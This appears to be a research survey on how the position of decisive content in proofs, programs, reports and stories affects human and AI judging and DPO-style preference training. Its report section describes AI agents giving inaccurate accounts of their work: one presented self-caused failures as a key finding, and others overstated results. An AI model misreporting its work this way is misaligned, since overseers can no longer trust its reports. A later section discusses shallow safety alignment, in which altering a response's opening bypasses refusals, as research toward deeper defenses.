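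Harder tasks can have the opposite effect. In the logic puzzles of *seqBench* (2025), models made their first error earlier when a puzzle needed a longer chain of steps or contained more distracting facts. In *MPBench* (2025), which covers problems with images as well as text, errors were most common at the fourth step and became rarer toward the start and the end. Where errors occur therefore seems to depend at least as much on the model and the task as on whether the text is a proof.

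### How well people agree about proofs

Grading proofs requires competent judges, and even they miss things. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They labeled each proof correct or incorrect and explained why.

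Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, then $0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$, so $p$ is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. Sometimes both judges will overlook the same error and agree that a bad proof is good, so the true error rate may be higher than 5%.

GPT-5 matched the human labels on 89.3% of 292 test proofs. That is close to the 90.4%, but a program that rejected every proof would have matched the labels on the 64% that were incorrect. Some AI judges did much worse than GPT-5, such as GPT-4.1, which matched 61.4%.

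Comparing proofs in pairs also helped to find correct ones. In one test, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem. A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. When the same model rated each proof individually and kept the best one, the chosen proof was correct 36% of the time. When it compared the proofs two at a time instead, this rose to 47%. So pairwise preferences can be useful for proofs even when correctness is all that matters.

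Finer grades are harder to agree on than a simple verdict. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 AI solutions to olympiad-style problems, graded by human experts. Without a reference solution, the best AI grader, o3, chose the correct category out of four for 54.0% of solutions, compared with about 25% for guessing.

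Luong and colleagues had better results with an automatic grader that received a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 models, its average scores correlated with the experts' averages at 0.93 to 0.96. But averaging over 30 problems hides many individual mistakes, and a preference label depends on the quality of just two responses. The researchers recommend using their grader to support human checking when individual grades matter.

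Experts can also disagree about partial credit. In *GTBench* (2026), experts graded AI proofs in graduate-level graph theory. Two graders' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 on one set of answers and 0.48 on answers that models wrote after being prompted to reason step by step.

Some of this disagreement is about what a proof has to spell out. *QEDBENCH* (2026) grades university-level proofs against two standards. One is the standard of an undergraduate course, and the other lets a proof leave out steps that a specialist would find trivial. So a missing justification near the end can be a fault under one standard and acceptable under the other. Researchers need to choose a standard before they can measure where the decisive content is.

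Reading every line of a proof may not be enough to check it, and research on eye movements suggests why. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked mathematicians and beginning undergraduates as they judged short arguments. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out the unstated reasons for each step. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. Even the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

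In a flawed proof, the missing reason often belongs between two lines, as in the invented proof about multiples of 24. An annotator whose mouse or eyes pass over both lines has read the text but may not have checked the step. Under PreferRead's reading measures, this annotator would count as having reached the end.

### Programs

Code outcomes seem to be settled earliest in Wang and Zhu's study. They ran four versions of Qwen3 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with tests. On average, most continuations passed the tests once 12–15% of a solution was written. Wang and Zhu suggest that the method is set early and the rest of the solution implements it.

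The comparison with starting from scratch covered mathematics and science questions but not code. HumanEval, the code benchmark, dates from 2021 and its tasks are short, so many of the continuations might have succeeded without any opening. The code result may therefore reflect how easy the tasks are more than any property of programs.

Later text could also introduce errors into a solution that started well. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B passed the tests on 64.6% of tasks when it wrote a full solution, and on 78.2% when the researchers stopped it early and used its continuations. This gain may be inflated, because the stopping rule as they define it counts correct continuations, which a user couldn't do without tests. Still, a careful judge of the full programs would have to look for bugs that the model introduced after a good start.

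Signs of good work seem to carry over from mathematics to code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the whole, and used them to choose the best of eight programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a single program was correct 14.2% of the time. Choosing with a scorer trained on mathematical steps raised this to 22.6%, compared with 18.7% for one trained on code. On another set, MBPP+, the scorer trained on code did slightly better. These results give some reason to expect that mathematics and code have more in common with each other than either has with chat, but they don't show where in the programs the useful signs were.

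A file's position in a code review can affect what reviewers notice. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan et al., 2022) examined review comments on 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects. Files near the top of the list received more comments than files further down, even after the researchers controlled for differences such as the number of added lines.

They then ran an experiment with 106 participants, who reviewed a change with two planted defects in different files. Half saw one defective file first and the other last, and the rest saw the reverse order. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if half of reviewers would find that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

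The participants were told to find defects, and annotators who are only choosing between two programs may be less thorough, so a preference signal that comes early in a long program could result from hurried review. But some faults are conspicuous wherever they are, such as the defect that people found equally well in either position.

Running a program avoids much of this problem. *BigCodeArena* (2025) is a platform where people compare two AI-written programs after running and trying both. Its developers collected more than 14,000 conversations, including over 4,700 with a preference between two responses. They found that most AI judges agreed with people's preferences more often when given the results of running the code.

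People comparing two programs may choose between them by running them rather than reading the code. Someone who asks for a web page with a working calculator can press its buttons and see which version gives the right total, wherever the bug is in the code. Cutting the two programs in half would then be a poor way to study the choice, since half a program often doesn't run.

### What is left to judge once a checker has run

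Tests and proof checkers can settle many questions before a person sees the responses. If one program passes good tests and the other fails, people usually don't need to judge which is better. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the previous ones.

The first thing left to judge in a proof is whether it proves what the user intended. A checker can confirm only that a formal theorem follows from its definitions. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of formal proofs in theoretical computer science, experts who cross-checked each other's work on this kind of question agreed 86% of the time on the central claim of a research paper and 90% of the time on the theorem's meaning in ordinary language.

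In an ordinary written proof, the decisive gap can be at any step, so a judge may have to look through the whole proof to find it. Once a computer has verified all the steps, the main risk is in the statement and the definitions behind it, which usually come first. Computer checking can therefore let a judge settle the outcome near the start of a proof that would otherwise be decided late.

People may also prefer one correct proof to another because it is clearer or shorter, but there is no agreed measure of these qualities. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tries to assess proof quality beyond correctness, relying mainly on automatic measures and AI judges. In the independent part of its human check, a single annotator judged only 22 pairs for each quality, which provides little evidence about what mathematicians would generally prefer. Clarity also tends to build up across a whole proof,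 and a good first paragraph doesn't guarantee that the rest will be clear.

Passing the tests shows only that a program works on the cases they cover. A faulty median function can pass every test if all the test lists have odd length. Even when two versions of `median` both return the correct number, one might start with `values.sort()`, which rearranges the user's own list, while the other sorts a copy. Tests that check only the returned number would miss this difference. An experienced programmer could prefer the second version after reading a single line, but someone comparing speed or ease of maintenance might need to read the whole program.

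People can prefer one of two wrong responses, perhaps because it is nearly right or better presented. Combining such pairs with those in which one or both responses are correct would make the results harder to interpret. Researchers should therefore record correctness separately and plot prefix accuracy for each group. When only one response is correct, the curve would mainly show when errors become detectable. When both are correct, it would show when other preferences become detectable, including those about tone and layout, which are often visible from the first lines.

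## Long reports and long-form writing: what judges agree on and what they miss

Most reports can't be run against tests the way programs can, so someone has to read them. Many open with a summary, but how far the first page determines a report's quality depends on how well the summary matches the analysis behind it.

### When the summary and the analysis disagree

Both of the invented boiler reports contained a sound table, but one summary gave the wrong conclusion from it. A report can also have the right summary and a faulty analysis. Suppose both reports recommend replacing the boiler, in the same words. One takes the running costs from the pool's gas bills, and the other takes them from a manufacturer's brochure that happens to give similar figures. The town would make the right decision after reading either summary, but only the report based on the gas bills would give it a good reason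 to. A scorer that saw only the summaries would have no basis for choosing the better report.

Real reports by AI agents have similar faults. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader would have to check the setup to discover that the finding was false.

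In another Epoch test, agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups overstated their results, so a judge who trusted the opening claims would have rated the work too highly.

Summaries also complicate prefix tests. A writer usually finishes the analysis before writing the summary, so the first page can contain conclusions from page 9. If prefix accuracy were high for reports, researchers could move the summaries to the end and repeat the test. A large drop would mean the scorer had relied on the summary. If accuracy barely changed, the scorer was probably using something else in the opening, such as the quality of the prose.

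### How closely AI judges match people

Most tests of AI judges use responses of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, whose texts average about 9,250 tokens. It combines six collections of texts that people have scored, ranked or compared. The researchers tested seven models as judges, one of them both with and without reasoning.

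The table shows the average accuracy of these eight judges, first with only the task and the texts, then with a rubric (a list of criteria).

| Texts | Median length in tokens | What people judged | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | 9,605 | Coverage, insight, following instructions, readability | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| Research reports with tables and layout | 9,610 | Logic, presentation, bias | 41.8% | 47.9% |
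| Scientific surveys | 35,949 | Structure | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| Scientific surveys | 35,949 | Content | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Creative writing | 2,179 | Creativity, style, emotional effect | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Medical reviews | 4,516 | Insight | 51.6% | 47.6% |
| Long chains of reasoning | 1,693 | Whether the final answer is correct | 54.9% | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues compare the overall average, about 56%, with the 50% expected from guessing, which makes the judges look worse than they are. For research reports, each judge scored one report at a time, and the researchers inferred its preferences from the scores. If two reports got the same score, the judge was counted as wrong unless people had also rated them equally. A judge that gave equal scores to a fifth of pairs and was right on 56% of the rest would have an accuracy of only about 45%.

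This seems to have happened with GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy on the reports with layout was 35.4%, which looks much worse than guessing, but its ranking of the reports correlated at 0.35 with the human ranking. A judge that was usually wrong would have a negative correlation. The researchers also counted a judgment as wrong if the text was too long for the model or the model refused to score it.

On the plain-text reports, the judges with a rubric did about as well as could be expected, given that the experts who scored those reports agreed with one another 68% of the time. The judges' figure and the experts' may not be directly comparable, and it should be easier to match the average of three experts than any one of them. Still, AI judges and experts seem to agree reasonably well on these reports when the criteria are explicit.

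They agreed much less about whether a medical review was insightful, and the rubric lowered the judges' accuracy. The people who rated the reports with layout focused on the quality of the document and did not check every fact, so a judge could match their ratings perfectly and still miss factual errors.

In the chains of reasoning, the final answer normally comes at the end. The judges' accuracy rose from 55% to 82% when they also received the correct answer, so AI judges can often use decisive content at the end of a long text if they know what to compare it with. Without the correct answer, they had to work out whether the solution was right, which is harder wherever the answer appears.

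A report can cover a lot and still barely address the user's main difficulty. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the direction of the molecule was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general instructions for the software, with only a few sentences on the uncertain direction. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, compared with a human score of 5.87. A judge that favors broad coverage could give such a report a high score based on its headings alone.

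LongJudgeBench compares shorter and longer texts within each collection, but it doesn't vary where the decisive content appears. Judges' accuracy generally fell with length for the reports with layout, the surveys and the chains of reasoning, but not for creative writing or medical reviews. The falls don't show that judges overlooked the endings, because longer texts may be harder to judge for other reasons.

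### Which of two texts comes first

For the medical reviews and the creative writing, each judge compared two texts directly, in both orders. A reliable judge should prefer the same text either way. On the medical reviews, GPT-5.2 changed its preference in 50 of 90 pairs (55.6%), choosing the review in the same position both times. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so in 23.3% of pairs.

This effect comes from the order of the two responses. Swapping them doesn't move any sentence within its own response, so the result doesn't show whether a judge gives more weight to openings or endings.

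A judge whose preference rarely changes when the responses swap order can still be inaccurate. When the preference does change, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. If judges always chose a side, their accuracy on the remaining pairs can be calculated from the published figures, and the table shows it for creative writing.

| Judge | Pairs in which the preference flipped | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on pairs that didn't flip |
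|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its preference on most pairs when it judged them twice, but it was fairly accurate on the rest. Developers could use it by keeping only the consistent pairs, though they would lose more than half of their data. Kimi K2.6 was much more consistent, but its preferences matched people's only slightly more often than chance.

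The order in which a judge receives two reports can still interfere with a study of how an error's position affects detection. When one report follows the other, the last page of the first is in the middle of the input and the last page of the second is at the end. In the study of financial documents, AI models on average found errors in the middle hardest to detect. A researcher who moved an error within a report would therefore need to test each version in both orders.

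### Errors planted in scientific papers

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 changed one or more passages in each paper to undermine one of its main claims. Five models then read the altered papers and listed up to ten passages that might contain serious errors, most serious first.

One of the papers was about reviewers who try to get assigned to each other's papers by bidding for them. In the original, a bid doubled the score used to match a reviewer to a paper, but in the altered version it added only 0.1. At the average text similarity in one of the paper's datasets, a bid now raised the score from 0.26 to 0.36 instead of 0.52. The altered version still included the claim that colluding reviewers could get up to 30% of the papers they wanted, even though bids had much less effect. Grok 4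 listed the formula sixth among its suspect passages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the error.

The models found fewer than half of the 713 errors:

| Model | Found in its first choice | Found in its top three | Found in its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
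| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 listed about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person would have to check about 22 passages for every planted error it found. Some of the other passages could contain real mistakes that were already in the papers.

These rates are probably lower than for ordinary errors, because Xi and colleagues removed errors that the model inserting them rated as easy or could find itself. Newer models would probably do better too. But the models were told to look for errors, and in an earlier study of 13 papers, models found fewer flaws when simply told to review the paper. Choosing the better of two reports is more like a general review, so even more errors might go unnoticed. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers also overlooked major errors and recommended accepting the papers.

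Xi and colleagues don't report the final detection rates by position, but their filtering gives a clue. After discarding the easy errors, they had each inserting model search the altered papers for its own errors, without telling it where they were. The share it missed can be calculated for errors confined to one part of a paper:

| Part of the paper | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Missed by GPT-5 |
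|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Literature review | 29 of 45 (64%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Methods | 628 of 1,273 (49%) | 238 of 541 (44%) |
| Experiments and results | 311 of 469 (66%) | 157 of 257 (61%) |

Both models missed more errors in the results than in the methods, which usually come earlier. The numbers for introductions are too small to draw much from. The kinds of errors may also differ between sections, as in the financial documents. The earlier step that removed easy errors took out a larger share of those in the results, so the ones left may have been unusually hard.

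An error can also affect several parts of a paper, and the models got credit for listing any affected passage, including a sentence stating the claim the error undermined. In the bidding example, a model could succeed by listing the 30% claim without mentioning the formula. FLAWS also doesn't plant the same error at different places in a paper, so it can't isolate the effect of position.

### When a high score isn't good enough

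Preferences between reports depend on how much each fault matters, which a rubric score may not reflect. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted items, a report that fails only the item on its main finding still scores 95%.

Epoch's tests compare rubric scores with what an employer would accept. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met mostly the easier items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

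Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. In the research tasks, models struggled to pick out the key findings. This fault is hard to see in a summary, because a summary of minor findings can be accurate and well written. A judge has to read the analysis to notice that the first page leaves out the most important result.

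The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If they do the same when labeling pairs of reports, their labels could reward the same omissions the models make.

An AI reviewer may also lack the evidence it needs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) evaluated AI-written papers with an automated reviewer and with a separate peer review that considered the material behind each paper. It concluded that nobody should trust the automated reviewer on its own.

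AI judges can disagree with experts even when they aren't judging a full report. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A reward model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. So AI judges may do poorly on reports partly because they haven't learned what experts value, and training on expert ratings could help.

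### Stories and essays

The ending of a story can change what a reader thinks of everything before it, and a story has no table or proof to check. Suppose two versions of a story are identical until the last page, where one resolves the plot and the other reveals it was all a dream. Some readers would feel cheated by the dream even if they had enjoyed every page before it, and no scorer could predict their preference from the pages the two versions share.

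The creative writing in LongJudgeBench comes from WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of preferences about fiction, poetry, non-fiction and other kinds of writing. It excludes responses with grammatical or factual errors and matches the two texts in each pair for length. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours, then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. WritingPreferenceBench includes a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

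Even with these clear preferences, the AI judges were right only about 58% of the time. Length and obvious mistakes, which can help a judge elsewhere, were of little use here. Chen and colleagues give one accuracy for all the creative writing. Their sample of 263 pairs across 51 genres, or about five per genre, is too small for a reliable breakdown by genre.

Evaluators scored whole texts, so the labels don't show whether endings mattered. But the separate scores for style and emotional effect could be used to test this. Style is usually visible from the first paragraph, while emotional effect may depend on how a story ends. If so, a scorer that sees only the first half of each text should predict the style scores well and the emotional scores less well.

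An AI judge that is right 58% of the time would be a poor scorer for this test. Its accuracy on whole texts is only 8 percentage points above chance, and with 263 pairs the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the recovered share could come out at almost any value. Researchers would need a better scorer or many more pairs.

A more direct test would combine two openings and two endings for the same story into four versions. Readers could compare versions that differ only in the opening, and versions that differ only in the ending. If readers agreed more about which ending was better than about which opening was better, that would suggest the endings mattered more, at least for that story. The same test would work for essays, as long as both endings follow from both openings.

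## What training does when the preference signal sits in the opening

A model can learn to write better endings only if training changes the words near the end. DPO's loss covers every token in both responses, but training often changes the first few tokens most. Some researchers have built methods that focus training even more on those early tokens, with good results on chat. Others see it as a weakness when training changes only the opening, especially for safety.

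### Why DPO can change the first words most

The score $s(y)$ in the DPO loss is a sum with one term for each token:

$$s(y) = \sum_t d_t, \qquad d_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every term counts equally, but some are easier to change than others. A response can begin in many reasonable ways, and each word then narrows the choice of the next. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2025) found that a model was much less certain about early tokens than later ones. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports a similar measurement, in which the probability of later tokens reached 0.9.

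Training can raise the log-probability of a token in the chosen response by at most 2.30 if the token's probability is 0.1, and by at most 0.11 if it is 0.9. It therefore takes about 22 tokens at 0.9 to match the possible gain from one token at 0.1. Near-certain tokens in the rejected response are also hard to push down. The model gives each possible token a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities. A small change to a token's score changes its log-probability nine times as much when its probability is 0.1 as when it is 0.9.

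A new opening also changes the rest of the response, even if training doesn't directly change the probabilities of later words. If "Yes, you can freeze it" becomes more likely than "It depends", a different explanation will usually follow. Repetition probably also strengthens the effect of training on openings. Thousands of responses start with "Certainly", so many preference pairs can shift the probability of that word in the same direction, while a sentence from the middle of an answer may never occur again.

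Shao and colleagues compared three open models before and after DPO and found the largest differences at the early tokens, as in Qi and colleagues' position curve. Xiao and colleagues stress that hundreds of later tokens dilute the opening's share of the total score, which seems to point the other way. Both can be true, since each early token may change a lot while the early tokens together make up a small part of the total score. Shao's and Xiao's teams both concluded that training should favor the opening.

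### Giving later words less weight

Shao and colleagues' method, temporal-decay DPO or D2PO, multiplies each token's term by a power of a constant $\gamma$ that is slightly below one:

$$L_{\text{D2PO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t d_t(y_w) - \sum_t \gamma^t d_t(y_l)\Big]\Big)$$

The first token is $t=0$ and has a weight of 1. If $\gamma$ is 1, the formula is ordinary DPO. The best value in their tests was 0.98, which gives these weights:

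| Position | Weight with $\gamma = 0.98$ |
|---|---|
| $t = 10$ | 0.82 |
| $t = 100$ | 0.13 |
| $t = 1{,}000$ | 0.0000000017 |

The weight halves about every 34 tokens. The weights add up to no more than 50, however long the response is, and the first 100 tokens account for 87% of that limit.

The researchers trained three chat models on prompts from UltraFeedback. Each model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to make a pair. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 general instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical queries. An AI judge compared each model's answers with a baseline model's, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

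| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, D2PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.4% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 66.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 53.3% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 62.3% |

Human evaluators also preferred D2PO. Four of them compared answers from the two versions of Gemma to 200 AlpacaEval prompts, and they chose the D2PO answer 116 times and the DPO answer 48 times, with 36 ties.

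Shao and colleagues also tried values of $\gamma$ slightly above one, which give later tokens more weight, and the results were worse than with ordinary DPO. They take this as evidence that early tokens are crucial. But the weights grow exponentially, so even with $\gamma = 1.01$, the token at $t=1{,}000$ would have about 21,000 times the weight of the first. Training could fail with weights this uneven even if the endings mattered a good deal, so a gentler increase would be a fairer test.

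Another of their variants used a power law, in which a token's weight falls with a power of its position. With an exponent of 1, for example, the weight would be 0.1 at the tenth token and 0.001 at the thousandth, so late tokens would keep far more weight than under D2PO. On Gemma, the power law scored 71.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 66.4% for D2PO, but did slightly worse on AlpacaEval. Its Arena-Hard answers were also longer, which may have raised its score. These results don't clearly favor the steepest cut to late tokens.

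### Cutting both responses to the same length

Xiao and colleagues' method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), changes the training data but not the loss function. If one response in a pair has 600 tokens and the other has 400, POET removes the last 200 tokens of the longer one and keeps the preference label. It leaves pairs of equal length unchanged.

The researchers also trained mainly on UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows win rates for DPO without and with POET.

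| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 12.9% → 24.7% | 10.6% → 17.7% | 11.2% → 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 16.9% → 28.4% | 14.4% → 21.4% | 18.6% → 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 65.9% → 70.4% | 63.3% → 58.2% | 36.3% → 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 78.4% → 79.7% | 76.1% → 72.2% | 61.2% → 61.7% |

Xiao and colleagues report a gain of 11.8 points for Mistral as the headline result in the version published in *Findings of ACL 2026*. The two models that were already chat models gained much less. Their uncorrected win rates fell, probably in part because their answers became shorter and the judge tends to favor long ones.

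Most of POET's gain over DPO may come from equal response lengths rather than from favoring openings. Xiao and colleagues also tested SamPO, which offsets differences in length by scoring a random subset of tokens from anywhere in the responses. It raised the Mistral model's win rate from 12.9% to 22.4%, a gain of 9.5 points compared with POET's 11.8. D2PO reached only 15.1% in the same comparison. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that already averages over the length of a response, SamPO didn't help, but POET still added 4.2 points.

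Shortening the responses further did little harm. When the researchers made the lengths equal and then kept only the first quarter of each response, the Mistral model scored 23.5%, nearly as much as with POET alone. Qi and colleagues found a similar result when they kept half of each response, but not when they kept a quarter.

POET depends on the better response still being better after the cut. To check this, Xiao and colleagues had a model finish the shortened responses and compared the results using a reward model. In three collections, the original ranking held for 93.8%, 98.5% and 98.9% of pairs. Training SimPO with POET on these collections changed the win rate by −2.8, +2.0 and +2.9 points, respectively. The collections also differed in how far apart the two responses were in quality, so the reversed rankings may not explain the whole loss in the first. But POET could still hurt performance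 on tasks where the cut reverses many more rankings.

Neither team trained on a collection of proofs, long programs or reports, or tested its models on writing them. Arena-Hard's technical queries are the closest test to long code. Both teams did test mathematics after training on general instructions. On GSM8K, POET raised accuracy in six of eight comparisons and lowered it in two. D2PO did slightly better than DPO on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems, though the Llama model scored 72.0% on GSM8K after D2PO, down from 78.5% before any preference training. These tests show whether chat training damaged mathematical ability, but they give little evidence of what either method would do with pairs of mathematical solutions.

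Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that POET may not suit tasks whose "decisive quality signal concentrates at the tail", such as mathematics with a crucial final answer. They add that developers rarely use DPO and similar methods for such tasks.

### Weighting words by what they contribute

Position is a crude guide to importance, and several newer methods use the content instead. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, asked a model which of two responses was better and measured how much attention each token received in that judgment. The first token initially got about 8% to 13%, depending on the model. They treated this as an artifact, because models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, and the responses mostly began with stock phrases of little importance. After they reset its weight to the average, words such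 as "Yes", "True" and "No" had some of the highest weights. The method beat ordinary DPO, but it was again tested on chat.

*GAW-PO* (2026) tends to give the most weight to the words where a rejected response first goes wrong, and less to words that follow from the mistake. In one example, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is an error. A method like this could in principle find a bad last step in a proof, wherever the proof ends.

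Research on reasoning gives less reason to favor the opening. In *Filter, Then Reweight* (2026), where a model learned from a stronger model's predictions, the weights for one mathematical solution rose toward the end, where the conclusions were, but this was a single example and didn't involve preferences. *GRPO-λ* (2025) tried several weightings in reinforcement learning for reasoning, including one that favored late tokens and one that favored both early and late tokens, and all of them beat equal weights. If different weightings can all help, a gain from favoring one part of a response is weak evidence that the preference signal is in that part. The cutoff experiments with PS-PPO suggest the same caution, because favoring early positions had no clear advantage.

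### When only the opening changes

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) named the opposing concern. Safety training is "shallow" if it mainly changes the first few words of a response, enough to make the model begin with a refusal. Such a model looks safe in ordinary tests, but if something leads it to begin differently, the rest of the response may be much like what it would have written without safety training.

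Safe responses from the Mistral model rose from 45.2% with DPO to 82.1% with POET. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase to how early refusals differ from compliant responses. But they used a normal test, which didn't check whether the model could recover after a bad start.

Later work has tried to extend safety beyond the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models often recognize harmful content partway through a response, and that inserting the marker for the start of the assistant's turn makes this recognition easier to detect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, added training aimed at places where the original model's behavior persisted and reduced the success of attacks by 48% to 98%.

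Researchers disagree about why training is shallow, and the answer matters for proofs and reports. Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal weakens at later positions because of how language models process text. If so, a mistake late in a response would be hard to correct through training, even when the judge based the preference label on that mistake.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, instead ties the signal to the point where the outcome is settled. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a finished response, given its text up to token $t$. Young proved that the pressure training puts on a position is the covariance between $h_t$ and the direction in which training can change the next token's log-probability:

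$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two words, and the expected harm is 0.8 after one and 0.1 after the other. The training pressure on the setting that makes one word more likely than the other is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.1) = 0.175$. If the expected harm later in the response is 0.8 whichever word comes next, the pressure there is zero, so training does not push the model toward either word.

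The proof doesn't require the score to measure harm. If $h_t$ were instead the chance that a proof written by the model turns out to be wrong, and the last step settled that, training would push on the last step. This is an inference from the mathematics, which assumes that the model trains on its own responses. DPO is designed to reach the same kind of solution but uses fixed pairs of responses, so a single pair can also push on words that come after the outcome is settled.

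Bach and colleagues studied safety, where the first words usually settle the outcome, so their measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations. A design in *ShallowDefend* (2026) gives more useful evidence because the model writes an assessment before committing to a decision. The difference between the trained and untrained models is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. This fits Young's explanation better, but the evidence comes from only one safety system, and the decision still comes before the main answer.

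Young's formula is also consistent with the earlier "Alright" result, in which rewarding the final answer changed the opening, because an opening that leads to better reasoning changes the expected outcome.

### Does training on one kind of task carry over to another?

The early position of the chat signal would matter less if training on chat also improved proofs and reports. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, offer some evidence about openings. They trained three small reasoning models separately on mathematics, code, safety and factual questions, using up to 1,000 examples for each. In some or all of the examples, they added a stock sentence promising a clear, logical response.

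With the sentence in every example, the 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.7% to 72.3%. The test had only 300 GSM8K questions, so this gain could be partly luck. The 7B model barely changed, and the 1.5B model fell from 55.0% to 51.7%. The 8B model's gain didn't carry over to harder mathematics problems, where it did slightly worse. All three models lost between 4 and 9 points on multiple-choice factual questions, and the results for code were mixed.

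Tomar and colleagues suggest that such sentences have a large effect because their words are hard to predict. In mathematics, the average loss on "Certainly" was 12.6, compared with 2.1 for all tokens, and a higher loss usually produces a larger training update. But they trained on single examples, without preferences, and their formula attaches the sentence to the prompt instead of the response, so this is only indirect evidence about what DPO does with openings.

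In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested carry-over more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy got mathematics problems and a reward for correct final answers. Another got chat prompts, with a reward model's scores as the reward.

| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
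| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
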